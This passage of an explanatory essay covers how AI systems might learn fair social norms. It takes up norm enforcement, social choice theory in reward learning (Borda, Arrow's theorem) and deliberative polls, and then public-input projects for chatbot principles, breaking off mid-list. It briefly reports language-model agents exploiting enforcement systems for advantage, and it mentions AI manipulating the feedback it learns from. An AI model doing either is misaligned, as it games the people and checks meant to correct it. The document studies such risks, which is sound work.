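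Institutions built for machines might reduce both problems. A city could convene a jury of residents to rule on sample cases and answer queries about unforeseen ones, then publish the rulings for developers to train on. The cars could adopt a new rule on the day the jury made it, instead of waiting to learn it from people's honking. A jury can't answer in the half second before a merge, though, so the car would usually rely on a prediction of what the jury would decide. The city would have to choose the jury fairly and keep checking those predictions against real rulings.

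### Learning an unjust norm

A machine that inferred norms from sanctions in Los Angeles in 1925 would have correctly concluded that the community disapproved of jaywalking. It would have had no reason to account for how car interests had helped create that disapproval. The phrase "whatever its content" covers unjust norms as well as good ones.

Some agents also sanction others for strategic gain. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to. Systems that estimated each agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated misbehaviour increasingly heavily resisted exploitation in three simulated environments, at similar or lower cost. A city could use the same idea against a taxi company that files false complaints about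 a rival's cars, but it would do little about a powerful group whose members sincerely and consistently punish the wrong people.

A machine could give more weight to courts than to local behavior, but it would need a reason to. The agents in Sarkar and colleagues' orchard learned to ignore an institution that the people around them didn't obey. In a segregated town after *Brown v. Board of Education*, they would have learned to ignore the US Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation, which the federal government had to enforce over local resistance.

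Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and that a person's preferences may reflect those norms rather than the person's interests. This is one reason they want standards that people can justify to one another, not just standards that people enforce.

### Giving machines the reasons

A machine needs some representation of reasons to distinguish a better norm from a merely popular one. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that preferences don't provide one. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings look like a difference in taste. They leave out that the first group cares about finding the truth and the second about human dignity, which is what the groups would discuss if they met. A record of preferences likewise makes the rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary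 shift.

Written principles do better, but Edelman and colleagues consider them too loose. "Be helpful" doesn't determine what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. They want *thick models of value*, which would represent how values and norms relate to one another and to the practices that give them their purpose. Under such a model, a new value could count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. For example, respect for the person you are talking to explains when to be honest and when to be tactful. A new norm could count as an improvement if it reliably leads a group to better outcomes.

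In one of their cases, an AI moderator bans members of a minority for using a slur that the group has reclaimed as a mark of identity. The moderator has followed its rule and the sanctions behind it. A better moderator would check whether it could justify this use of the rule to the people affected, and would find that it couldn't.

The "full stack" in the title means that institutions as well as machines need alignment. A user wants meaningful connection, the platform measures this as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue, so even an AI system that serves its company perfectly may fail the user. This helps explain why Gilbert distrusts a company that adds residents' complaints to its reward as penalty terms, which give the engineers a number without the reason for the complaint.

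Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Their remedy for slow democracy is also risky. They imagine a private company whose AI obtains permits for a large building project before the people it will displace can respond, and they propose AI representatives that know residents' values and can negotiate for them at the same speed. Such a representative might prevent a disaster, but it can only extrapolate from what residents have already said, and residents might have changed their minds after hearing the plan. Delaying the permit would often be simpler, and Edelman and colleagues themselves list the legitimacy of such representatives as an open question.

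### Living together without agreeing

Gilbert, and to some extent Edelman and colleagues, hope that exchanging reasons will bring people closer together. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that anyone should count on this. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would come to agree on one ethics. They accept that better information and discussion can resolve some disagreements, but argue that others persist because they come from incompatible ways of life.

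Conventions, norms and institutions let people cooperate without sharing values. Traffic law, for example, lets strangers with different destinations and abilities cross a city safely. People may obey a rule they dislike because they accept the process that produced it, fear punishment by the state, benefit from the system, or are in the habit of obeying.

This weakens the case for consensus. Residents can stop negotiating at a settlement that half of them think is wrong, just as people who dislike a speed limit can accept the council's right to set it.

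For AI, Leibo and colleagues draw four design principles:

- Systems should know the context they are working in.
- Communities should be able to adapt the systems they use, within wider limits.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Authority should be spread over many overlapping bodies, from users to regulators.

They answer the charge of relativism by saying that although norms vary, researchers can rigorously study how people learn norms, adapt them and resolve conflicts. That would help to show whether an arrangement will last, but a lasting arrangement can be unfair. For example, a street where pedestrians give way because the cars would hit them is stable. Two of the four reasons for obedience, fear of the state and habit, can support a bad rule as easily as a good one.

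They also consider AI systems powerful enough to manipulate the feedback they learn from, and propose decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but don't describe how to build it. Ye and Steinhardt's escalating penalties are a start towards such feedback, at least in simulation.

### Who negotiates for a street

Letting each community adapt its own systems works well for a chatbot, which a religious school and a comedy club can set up differently. It is harder with cars, because they cross between neighbourhoods and affect people who never chose them. A suburb might want cars to get its commuters downtown quickly, while the neighbourhood in between might want them to slow down. Overlapping authorities represent both places, but some authority still has to decide when they conflict, as in the dispute between London and the national government over permits.

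Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate a role's standards, and that each should receive a justification they could not reasonably reject. They give three answers for cases where people can't agree. First, developers can use the standards people *would* agree to, which the machine or its designers work out by imagining the negotiation. Second, each group can run its own system if that system hardly affects anyone else. Third, where a system does affect others, people can still change which agreements are feasible, and they have reason to negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

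The first answer is sensible for small gaps in an existing agreement, such as who goes first when a delivery van blocks one lane. For a large question, it replaces the negotiation with an estimate of how it would have gone, and whoever makes the estimate has to assume what each side wants and how much power it has. The second answer doesn't apply to public roads. That leaves the third answer, a hope that the parties will negotiate, to cover the cases that worried Gilbert most.

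The paper concludes that if machines are to follow standards that we would collectively endorse, "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them". The residents of a street with a new taxi fleet may never have met, and neither the company nor its cars can learn a standard from them until they have some way to agree on one.

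## Can conflicting preferences be combined fairly into one objective?

Residents who have never met can still settle on a standard by voting, if they accept the result. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. Researchers in the field can reply directly to Gilbert that anyone who fits one reward function to many people's judgements is already using some rule to combine them, and so should choose that rule openly and find out what it does.

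Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes one true reward function, which every rater reports with some random error. That is reasonable if raters are checking whether a chatbot gave the right stopping distance for a wet road, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If raters disagree about whether taxis belong on a residential street, the same assumption treats the smaller group's view as error. Conitzer and colleagues expect that deliberately choosing a rule for combining preferences will be fairer and more widely accepted, and that a broader group of raters will notice things a narrow one would miss.

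### The voting rule inside reward learning

Suppose a town wants a rule for taxis on a residential street and is considering three options:

- A: taxis may drive through
- B: taxis may enter only to pick up or drop off
- C: no taxis at all

60% of residents rank these A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
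| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, which makes A the *Condorcet winner*. But B has the highest average, or *Borda score*.

Reward learning picks B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents a theorem that standard reward learning ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any reward to each answer.

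The proof is short. It uses the formula given earlier, which predicts the share of people who prefer one option to another from the gap between their rewards. Fitting adjusts each reward until no small change would improve the predictions. For B, calculus shows that this happens exactly when B's average predicted share equals its actual average share, and the same is true of every other option. Now let f(t) be the average share that an option with reward t would win, on the model's predictions, against an option drawn at random from the list. An option with a higher reward wins a larger share, so f always rises with t. Each option's Borda score equals f of its reward, so a higher score must go with a higher reward. (A random draw sometimes compares an option with itself, which counts as a tie. This changes the scores slightly but not their order.)

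In the taxi example, if C's reward is set to 0, the best fit gives A a reward of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model predicts that 58% of residents prefer B to A, when only 40% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when all of them do. These large errors offset each other, so the predicted and actual percentages both average 70%.

Engineers next train the system to favour high-reward options, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose it starts equally likely to choose each of the three options. With a heavy penalty, it might choose B 51% of the time and A 38% after training. If the penalty is ten times lighter, the same small gap in fitted rewards leads it to choose B 95% of the time.

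There is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of residents rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness. A town might well want the compromise, but others think a majority should get its way. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) object that standard reward learning can pass over an option that three out of five people rank first.

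The influence of C is harder to defend. Every resident prefers B to C, so C, a complete ban, cannot win. But if the town takes C off the list, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Whoever drew up the list has therefore decided the result, perhaps without noticing.

A routine step in preparing the data, which an engineer may think of as removing noise from the labels, can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward. This turns the method into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many of these head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first and the street opens to through traffic.

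### Three rules, three winners

Conitzer and colleagues suggest making the rule for combining preferences a visible part of training. A jury, rather than one rater, would rank several answers. The developer would then combine the jurors' rankings by a stated rule and train the reward function on the combined ranking. Another version first trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then combines the predicted ratings of a sample that represents everyone affected. In both versions, people can change the rule and see what effect that has.

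Their example shows how much may change. In it, 23 voters rank three options: 4 rank them A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A.

| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for first place and one for second: C gets 25, B 24 and A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
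| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule ignores the narrowest majority, A over B | B |

All three rules treat voters equally, and respectable organisations could use any of them. The ballots don't show which one is right.

An explicit rule can also reduce the incentive to exaggerate, which earlier sections described in assistance games with several people. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters whose honest scores for an answer are 3, 6 and 6. If the first rater reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what that rater wanted. The median is 6 either way, so the lie gains nothing. But the median also ignores how far the dissatisfied rater is from the others, so a developer who uses it gives up some information to encourage honest scores.

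### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid all such trouble. In his framework, a *social welfare function* takes a ranking of the same options from each person and returns a collective comparison of those options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that one might want such a function to meet:

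| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The function gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x above y |
| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others prefer |
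| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y |

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no social welfare function meets all five.

This applies to any method that turns people's rankings into a single reward. A reward function gives each option a number, so it always produces an ordering. A method that accepts every combination of rankings, respects unanimity and has no dictator must therefore violate independence. The Borda score, for example, violates independence. Suppose the 60% in the taxi example move the ban from last place to second and now rank A, C, B. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, but A now scores 0.6 and B 0.4, which reverses their order.

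Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes that a voting rule for training AI can satisfy the other conditions only if it gives all authority to a single rater. That is correct, but developers can drop one of those conditions instead. Conitzer and colleagues take the later research to show that, in general, independence should be dropped. Often little is lost by doing so. The 40% who want B rank A below even a complete ban, which is some evidence that they strongly dislike through traffic. A rule that uses only people's rankings of A against B has to ignore that evidence.

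The theorem's conclusion can also be avoided in other ways. A majority vote between two options meets all the conditions. Some groups' preferences also follow patterns that keep majorities from forming a cycle. And Arrow admitted only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Harsanyi's weighted sum, which Russell relied on, uses the strength of preferences and so falls outside the theorem, but someone then has to measure the passenger's and the resident's preferences on one scale. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to conclude that direct public input is untenable, since the properties a voting rule should have depend on what people are deciding.

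Collecting more data doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies the more realistic case in which a developer consults only a sample of people on a sample of issues. For yes-or-no questions, if the sample is large enough, the majority's choices are nearly as good for the whole population as the best available ones. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many answers. But for issues with three or more outcomes, Qiu proved an impossibility result similar to Arrow's for rules that work from samples. A bigger survey would show the town its residents' rankings more accurately, but the town would still have to choose how to combine them.

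### Ten ways of writing the same answer

An old problem with voting is that listing near-identical versions of an option can change which option wins. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The problem is worse with a language model than in an election with a short list of candidates, because the model can produce endless versions of an answer.

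Borda scores have a similar weakness, because they depend on how often each answer appears among the answers that raters compare. Suppose a language model drafts the taxi rules and some drafts are rewordings of the ban. Residents' preferences stay the same throughout, and the drafts that don't ban taxis are evenly divided between A and B:

| Share of drafts that ban taxis | A's score | B's score | Winner |
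|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | A |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | Tie |
| 30% | 0.565 | 0.615 | B |

So B wins if the model happens to write enough versions of a rule that everyone likes less than B.

Halpern and colleagues describe weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other. Ten rewordings of the ban then share roughly the weight that one would have had. If preferences change smoothly as answers change, this weighting provably keeps rewards nearly constant when someone adds a near-duplicate. But the guarantee depends on how engineers measure similarity and on which space of answers they consider. If their measure gives the ban 15% of the space, A wins, and if it gives the ban 25%, B wins. The result then depends on a technical choice instead of an accident of sampling, which is an improvement mainly if somebody checks the effects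 of that choice.

### When everyone agrees and still loses

A reward model for real use has to score answers nobody has rated, so it must calculate rewards from features of the answers and can't set each reward independently. This restriction can make it violate even the weak Pareto condition, which ordinary Borda counting satisfies. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

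*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with only one rater, which makes the cause easy to see. The version here uses invented numbers and labels. The rater judges driving plans by speed and by clearance from cyclists, giving half a point for each unit of speed and one point for each unit of clearance. The reward model learns its own two weights, whose squares must add up to 1.

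| Plan | Speed | Clearance | Rater's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers the careful plan to the ordinary one, but the best-fitting weights, about 1 for speed and 0.06 for clearance, rank them the other way around. Weights of 0.45 and 0.89 would rank all three plans correctly, but they would also lower the model's predicted probability that the fast plan beats the other two, and the fitting procedure penalizes that more than one small mistake. The fast plan differs greatly from the others, so the two comparisons involving it dominate the fit.

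With several raters, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary. When they disagree about a feature, a large weight on it makes the prediction badly wrong for one side, so their disagreement limits the weights.

Using a more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily prevent this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it can still occur, even with only three voters, if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a simple neural network of any fixed width above one with a suitable limit on its parameters. The proofs use carefully arranged options, so they show that the failure is possible but not that it is common. Complete agreement is also rare among thousands of raters. The failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, because an answer could then be worse than another on every principle and still earn a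 higher reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the data to fix this. If the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly, and each pair of answers differs by the same amount, a weighted-sum reward satisfies unanimity under some further assumptions. In the example above, the developer would show the rater more pairs with large differences in clearance. Even with ideal data, the reward can contradict a consistent majority.

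### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose 60 residents prefer through traffic and 40 prefer a quiet street. The vote is 60 to 40 however much each resident stands to gain or lose. If each of the 60 would gain 0.1 from through traffic and each of the 40 would lose 0.9, the town as a whole would lose 30. If each of the 60 would gain 0.9 and each of the 40 would lose 0.1, the town would gain 50.

Halpern and colleagues give bounds on how much welfare this missing information can cost. They use a model in which each person's reward for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. The *distortion* of a method is the welfare of the best answer divided by the welfare of what the method chooses, in the worst case that fits the data. When η is large:

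| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | At least about η/2 |
| Standard reward learning, with no penalty for moving away from the original behaviour | At least about η, and at most proportional to η² |
| Nash learning, described below | At most about η/2 |

If η is 20 and we ignore the smaller terms, the best method could in the worst case deliver only a tenth of the available welfare, and standard reward learning a twentieth or less. The bounds get worse as people become more reliable, because someone who always picks the better answer gives no sign of how much better it is. If they wavered, we could tell that the two were close.

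These are worst cases, and ordinary performance may be far better. They also assume the goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards, which is contestable. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but multiplying the rewards of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so a town that cares about equality might use the product instead.

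One comparison per person can't show how strongly people hold their preferences. The answers will split evenly if nobody cares, and also if a town is bitterly and evenly divided. Two comparisons per person can reveal the difference under mild conditions. For instance, people who don't care will often contradict themselves when asked the same question twice, and people with strong views rarely will. The time a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strong their preference is. Both measures are easy to collect, so a developer who wants to know how much a rule would hurt the losing side has little excuse for asking each person only one question.

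### Doing without the single reward

When majorities form a cycle, any ranking has to overrule one of them. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by choosing an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority comparison. For the 23 voters above, the probabilities are 27% for A, 64% for B and 9% for C.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to a language model. Engineers build a model of how often people prefer one answer to another. They then train the language model against versions of itself, and it wins when people would prefer its answer. The aim is a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. The method doesn't use a single reward function, so it doesn't force the preferences into a ranking. In the idealised case this policy is a maximal lottery, which is why it attains the best bound in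 the table.

The lottery has its own biases. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. In the taxi example the winner is A, so the 40% who rank through traffic last get nothing, whereas the Borda score would have given them their first choice. Near-copies of an answer can still affect the lottery, though exact copies don't. Random choice also suits some tasks better than others. A chatbot can give different answers to a controversial question on different days, but a car that decides at random whether to give way would endanger everyone who has to predict what it will do.

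Halpern and colleagues also describe ways to keep several reward functions, one for each group of raters or even one for each user. The system can then show several answers side by side or choose the one that suits the user. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest that a group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up and go to two, but neighbours who share a street don't have that option.

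### Three choices before the vote

All these methods start with a list of options and a set of people. In Arrow's framework too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the problem of finding a rule arises only after someone has fixed both. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who want a machine to follow society's views must therefore make three choices themselves:

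- *standing*: whose views count
- *measurement*: how to find out what those views are
- *aggregation*: how to combine them

Driving illustrates the problems of standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum cites a finding that the energy an autonomous vehicle uses per mile varies by 13% with its programming. A car that learns how fast to go from its passengers gives standing only to them, although its emissions also affect other people and future generations. The measurement problem appears in Baum's example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her behavior will speed, while one that asks how she thinks she ought to drive will save energy, and a designer could defend either as following her true view. The aggregation problem arises if one person holds that heavy pollution is never acceptable and another that nobody may restrict how people drive. If each treats their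 value as beyond any trade-off, a designer who puts finite weights on both has misrepresented both.

Baum's main point is that nobody can leave these choices to the machine, because they determine how it makes decisions. Similarly, a vote can change who belongs to the electorate, but the original electorate decides whether to make that change. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

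In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) raise the same objection to Conitzer and colleagues (Seth Baum wrote the 2020 paper). In their view, combining people's preferences doesn't replace moral reasoning but "merely relocates it", often to where it is harder to see. They add that some decisions perhaps shouldn't go to a collective vote. For example, a person who wants their own phone to block nude images has a good claim to decide that alone.

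The objection is right about systems that average their training data without disclosing it. It is less fair to Conitzer and colleagues, who ask who should give feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They suggest citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possible answers. Their proposal still requires moral choices, but it lets people inspect them, and a voting rule can't be expected to do much more.

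### Does deliberation come back?

Making the rule explicit doesn't settle who chooses it. A town could vote on its voting rule, but it would first need an electorate and a rule for that vote. In practice, this regress usually stops at an institution that people already accept. For many local questions, existing authority can settle the electorate and the rule as well as the standard. For example, the law defines who may vote for a city council and how the council decides, so a company could use the council's decision as the standard for a street without anyone debating voting theory.

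Existing authority helps less when a fleet carries commuters from one community through another, as in the earlier suburb example. If the company surveys its customers, it has in effect decided whose preferences count. It can't use the survey's result to justify that decision, because a survey of residents along the route might have produced the opposite result.

The case for deliberation is strongest when people are choosing which options to rank. In the taxi example, the winner depends on whether a complete ban is on the list, and the ballots can't show whether it belongs there. Residents might say that nobody seriously proposes a ban, that a family with a disabled child would need an exception, or that a fourth option, such as allowing taxis only in the daytime, would suit nearly everyone. The fourth option would be new information about what the town could do, which the rankings didn't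 contain.

People can also manipulate society's values before those values are combined. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers attempts to change those values, or even who belongs to society, in order to influence the AI systems that follow them. The American car industry did something similar before such systems existed, when it changed public attitudes toward jaywalking. A voting rule can guard against insincere votes, but not against sincere votes shaped by a misleading campaign.

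Social choice methods can still help a town decide which questions are worth discussing. A developer could run the same rankings through several reasonable rules and several lists of options. If one option keeps winning, there is little to argue about. The voting system built from the Moral Machine's data came close to this, since its average model and a vote among the individual models nearly always agreed. If removing the ban from the list changes the winner, the council knows it has to discuss in person whether the ban belongs there.

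It is unclear whether a meeting would handle that question well. Baum doubts that groups reason better than individuals, citing groupthink, people's habit of favouring their own side, and the many distinguished moral philosophers who worked mostly alone.

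## Does deliberation produce results an objective could use?

Political scientists have measured how discussion before a vote affects people's preferences, so we can check Baum's doubts about groups against evidence. For an engineer to use the result, the group must also produce something definite enough to put into a reward function or into the written principles that developers use to train a chatbot.

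### Three neighbours and a speed limit

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are choosing a speed limit for their street, in miles per hour.

| Resident | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Ben | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Cleo | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Ana and Cleo prefer a limit of 20 over 30, Ana and Ben prefer 30 over 40, and Ben and Cleo prefer 40 over 20. Each limit loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, which no reward function can represent.

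Cleo is the only one who puts the middle option last. Perhaps she thinks 30 is too slow for through traffic and too fast for children, so the limit should suit one or the other. If the discussion leads her to rank the limits 40, 30, 20, then 30 beats 20 with her vote and Ben's, and beats 40 with Ana's and Ben's.

The residents' preferences are now *single-peaked*, meaning the options can be ordered, here from slow to fast, so that everybody has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Nobody gains by exaggerating. If Cleo claimed to want 70, for example, the median would still be 30.

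Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argued that deliberation can help create the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results. The neighbours wouldn't need to agree on a speed, only on what they disagree about, such as how to trade quick journeys against safety. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, calls this a *meta-consensus*. If it makes everyone's preferences single-peaked, majority voting avoids Arrow's impossibility result, because that result assumes that any combination of rankings is possible.

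The discussion can still favour one side. With three options, preferences are single-peaked whenever there is an option that nobody ranks last. In the first table, each limit is somebody's last choice. Any one of the neighbours could fix this by swapping their second and third choices, but the winner depends on who does it:

| Who swaps | New ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20, 40, 30 | 40 |
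| Ben | 30, 20, 40 | 20 |
| Cleo | 40, 30, 20 | 30 |

A persuasive neighbour could therefore decide the speed limit by changing one person's second choice. Cleo's original view, that a street should be clearly either a through road or a place to live, was defensible. The cycle disappeared because Cleo, the only person who held that view, gave it up.

Single-peaked preferences don't solve the problems of reward learning either. In the taxi example in the last section, nobody ranked the compromise last, so the preferences were already single-peaked, yet standard reward learning didn't select the majority's favourite. To benefit from discussion, a developer would also have to change the rule for combining preferences.

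### Weekends in Texas and New Haven

Researchers have tested Dryzek and List's idea with *deliberative polls*. They interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants question competing experts and talk in small groups, where moderators try to stop anyone from dominating. At the end, participants answer the interview questions again.

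List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed nine of these polls, covering thirteen issues. For each issue they looked for the line-up of options that fitted the most participants' rankings, and recorded the share of participants it fitted. In the speed-limit example, this share rises from two thirds to 100%. In the polls it rose by 10 percentage points on average, but not on issues that people had already heard a lot about:

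| How much attention the issue had received | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little, such as electricity policy in Texas | 7 | 49% | +14 points |
| Some, such as the goals of electricity policy | 3 | 31% | +12 points |
| A lot, such as the future of the British monarchy | 3 | 75% | −1 point |

The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. In that poll, half the participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the rise on taxes came around the time they discussed taxes, so the discussion probably caused it. Across the polls, the share rose by 15 points among participants who ended up knowing more facts about the issue and by 5 points among the rest. This suggests that people were learning, not just copying politicians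 they liked.

On nine of the thirteen issues, people's first choices were more spread out after the weekend than before it. List and colleagues remark that participants "come to agree about what they are disagreeing about".

But on all thirteen issues, one option could already beat or tie with every other before the discussion began, so discussion wasn't needed to produce such an option. List also cites several studies suggesting that cycles are rare even when people haven't deliberated.

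For someone building an objective, it matters more that the winning option changed on eight of the thirteen issues. At the poll for SWEPCO, a Texas electricity company, participants ranked ways to meet the demand for power. Among those who gave a first choice, support changed like this:

| First choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New wind or solar plants | 69% | 29% |
| Energy conservation | 17% | 51% |
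| New fossil-fuel plants | 11% | 13% |
| Buying power from elsewhere | 3% | 7% |

If the company had fitted a reward function to the first answers, the function would have favoured building new plants, but after one weekend most of the same people wanted to save energy instead. A larger survey beforehand would have measured the original preferences more precisely without revealing the later ones. This is good evidence for Gilbert's view that deliberation does something that collecting more data doesn't.

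This doesn't prove that the second set was better. The share of factual questions participants answered correctly rose by about 22 percentage points after the discussion, which is encouraging, but knowing more about power stations doesn't settle how much clean air is worth. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, co-wrote the study, so results from people with less invested in the method would be useful.

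People who didn't take part in a deliberation may also not accept its result. At a deliberative poll before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, first-choice support for a president appointed by parliament rose from 21% to 64%. Australian voters then rejected that model in the referendum by about 55% to 45%. If a developer adopts the answer of a few hundred people who have talked an issue over, millions of others may reasonably ask why their own answer didn't count.

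### An impossibility theorem for discussion

Social choice theorists have studied discussion as strictly as they study voting. List describes a model in which everyone starts with a ranking, a discussion takes place, and everyone leaves with a ranking that may be different. We might want any such procedure to meet five conditions:

- It works for every combination of starting rankings.
- Everyone leaves with a proper ranking, without cycles.
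- If everyone agrees at the start, they still agree at the end.
- People don't always ignore their own starting views.
- How people finally rank two options depends only on how everyone first ranked those two.

With more than two options, the only procedure that meets all five is one in which nobody ever changes their mind.

The last condition is the obvious one to give up, since Cleo might sensibly change her mind about 20 and 30 after hearing what Ben thinks of 40. But without it, people may gain by misstating their views in the discussion. Replacing a vote with a discussion therefore doesn't remove the incentive to mislead that we saw earlier in assistance games with several people. The theorem doesn't show that deliberation fails, any more than Arrow's theorem shows that voting fails.

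### Public input into chatbots

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a *constitution*, a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to help write one. On the website Polis, participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The process was nearly all voting because participants could not reply to one another, though reading other people's suggestions may have changed some minds.

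The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two groups with similar opinions. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is 0.38. If 86% of each group agrees, it is 0.74. Only statements that scored above about 0.72 went into the constitution.

This scoring protects each group from the other, but not a minority spread across both. If 10% of each group strongly object to a statement and everyone else agrees, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and is included. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is an accurate description of how it treats that minority.

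The researchers also made some important choices themselves. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's existing one. They also removed suggestions that this kind of training couldn't carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Removing them was sensible, but it meant people could comment on how a chatbot should talk but not on what else it should be able to do.

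Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. The public's votes therefore changed how a trained system behaved. It is less clear whether the system did what the voters asked, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out the same gap.

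OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside.

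The participants judged the answers individually, and what OpenAI calls "deliberation" was its own internal review of the proposed changes. The reviewers had good reason to look beyond the rankings, since someone who judges a single persuasive political message can't see the danger of sending a million of them. But the public had no part in that discussion, and OpenAI didn't check the final wording with them. The company lists this among the project's limitations and says people need more context and more time to deliberate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in such work.

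In the British workshops on self-driving cars, by contrast, people discussed the issues at length, but no car drove differently as a result.

### A mediator that keeps people apart

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that comes closer to combining discussion with a usable result. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, typically of five people, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

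1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them.
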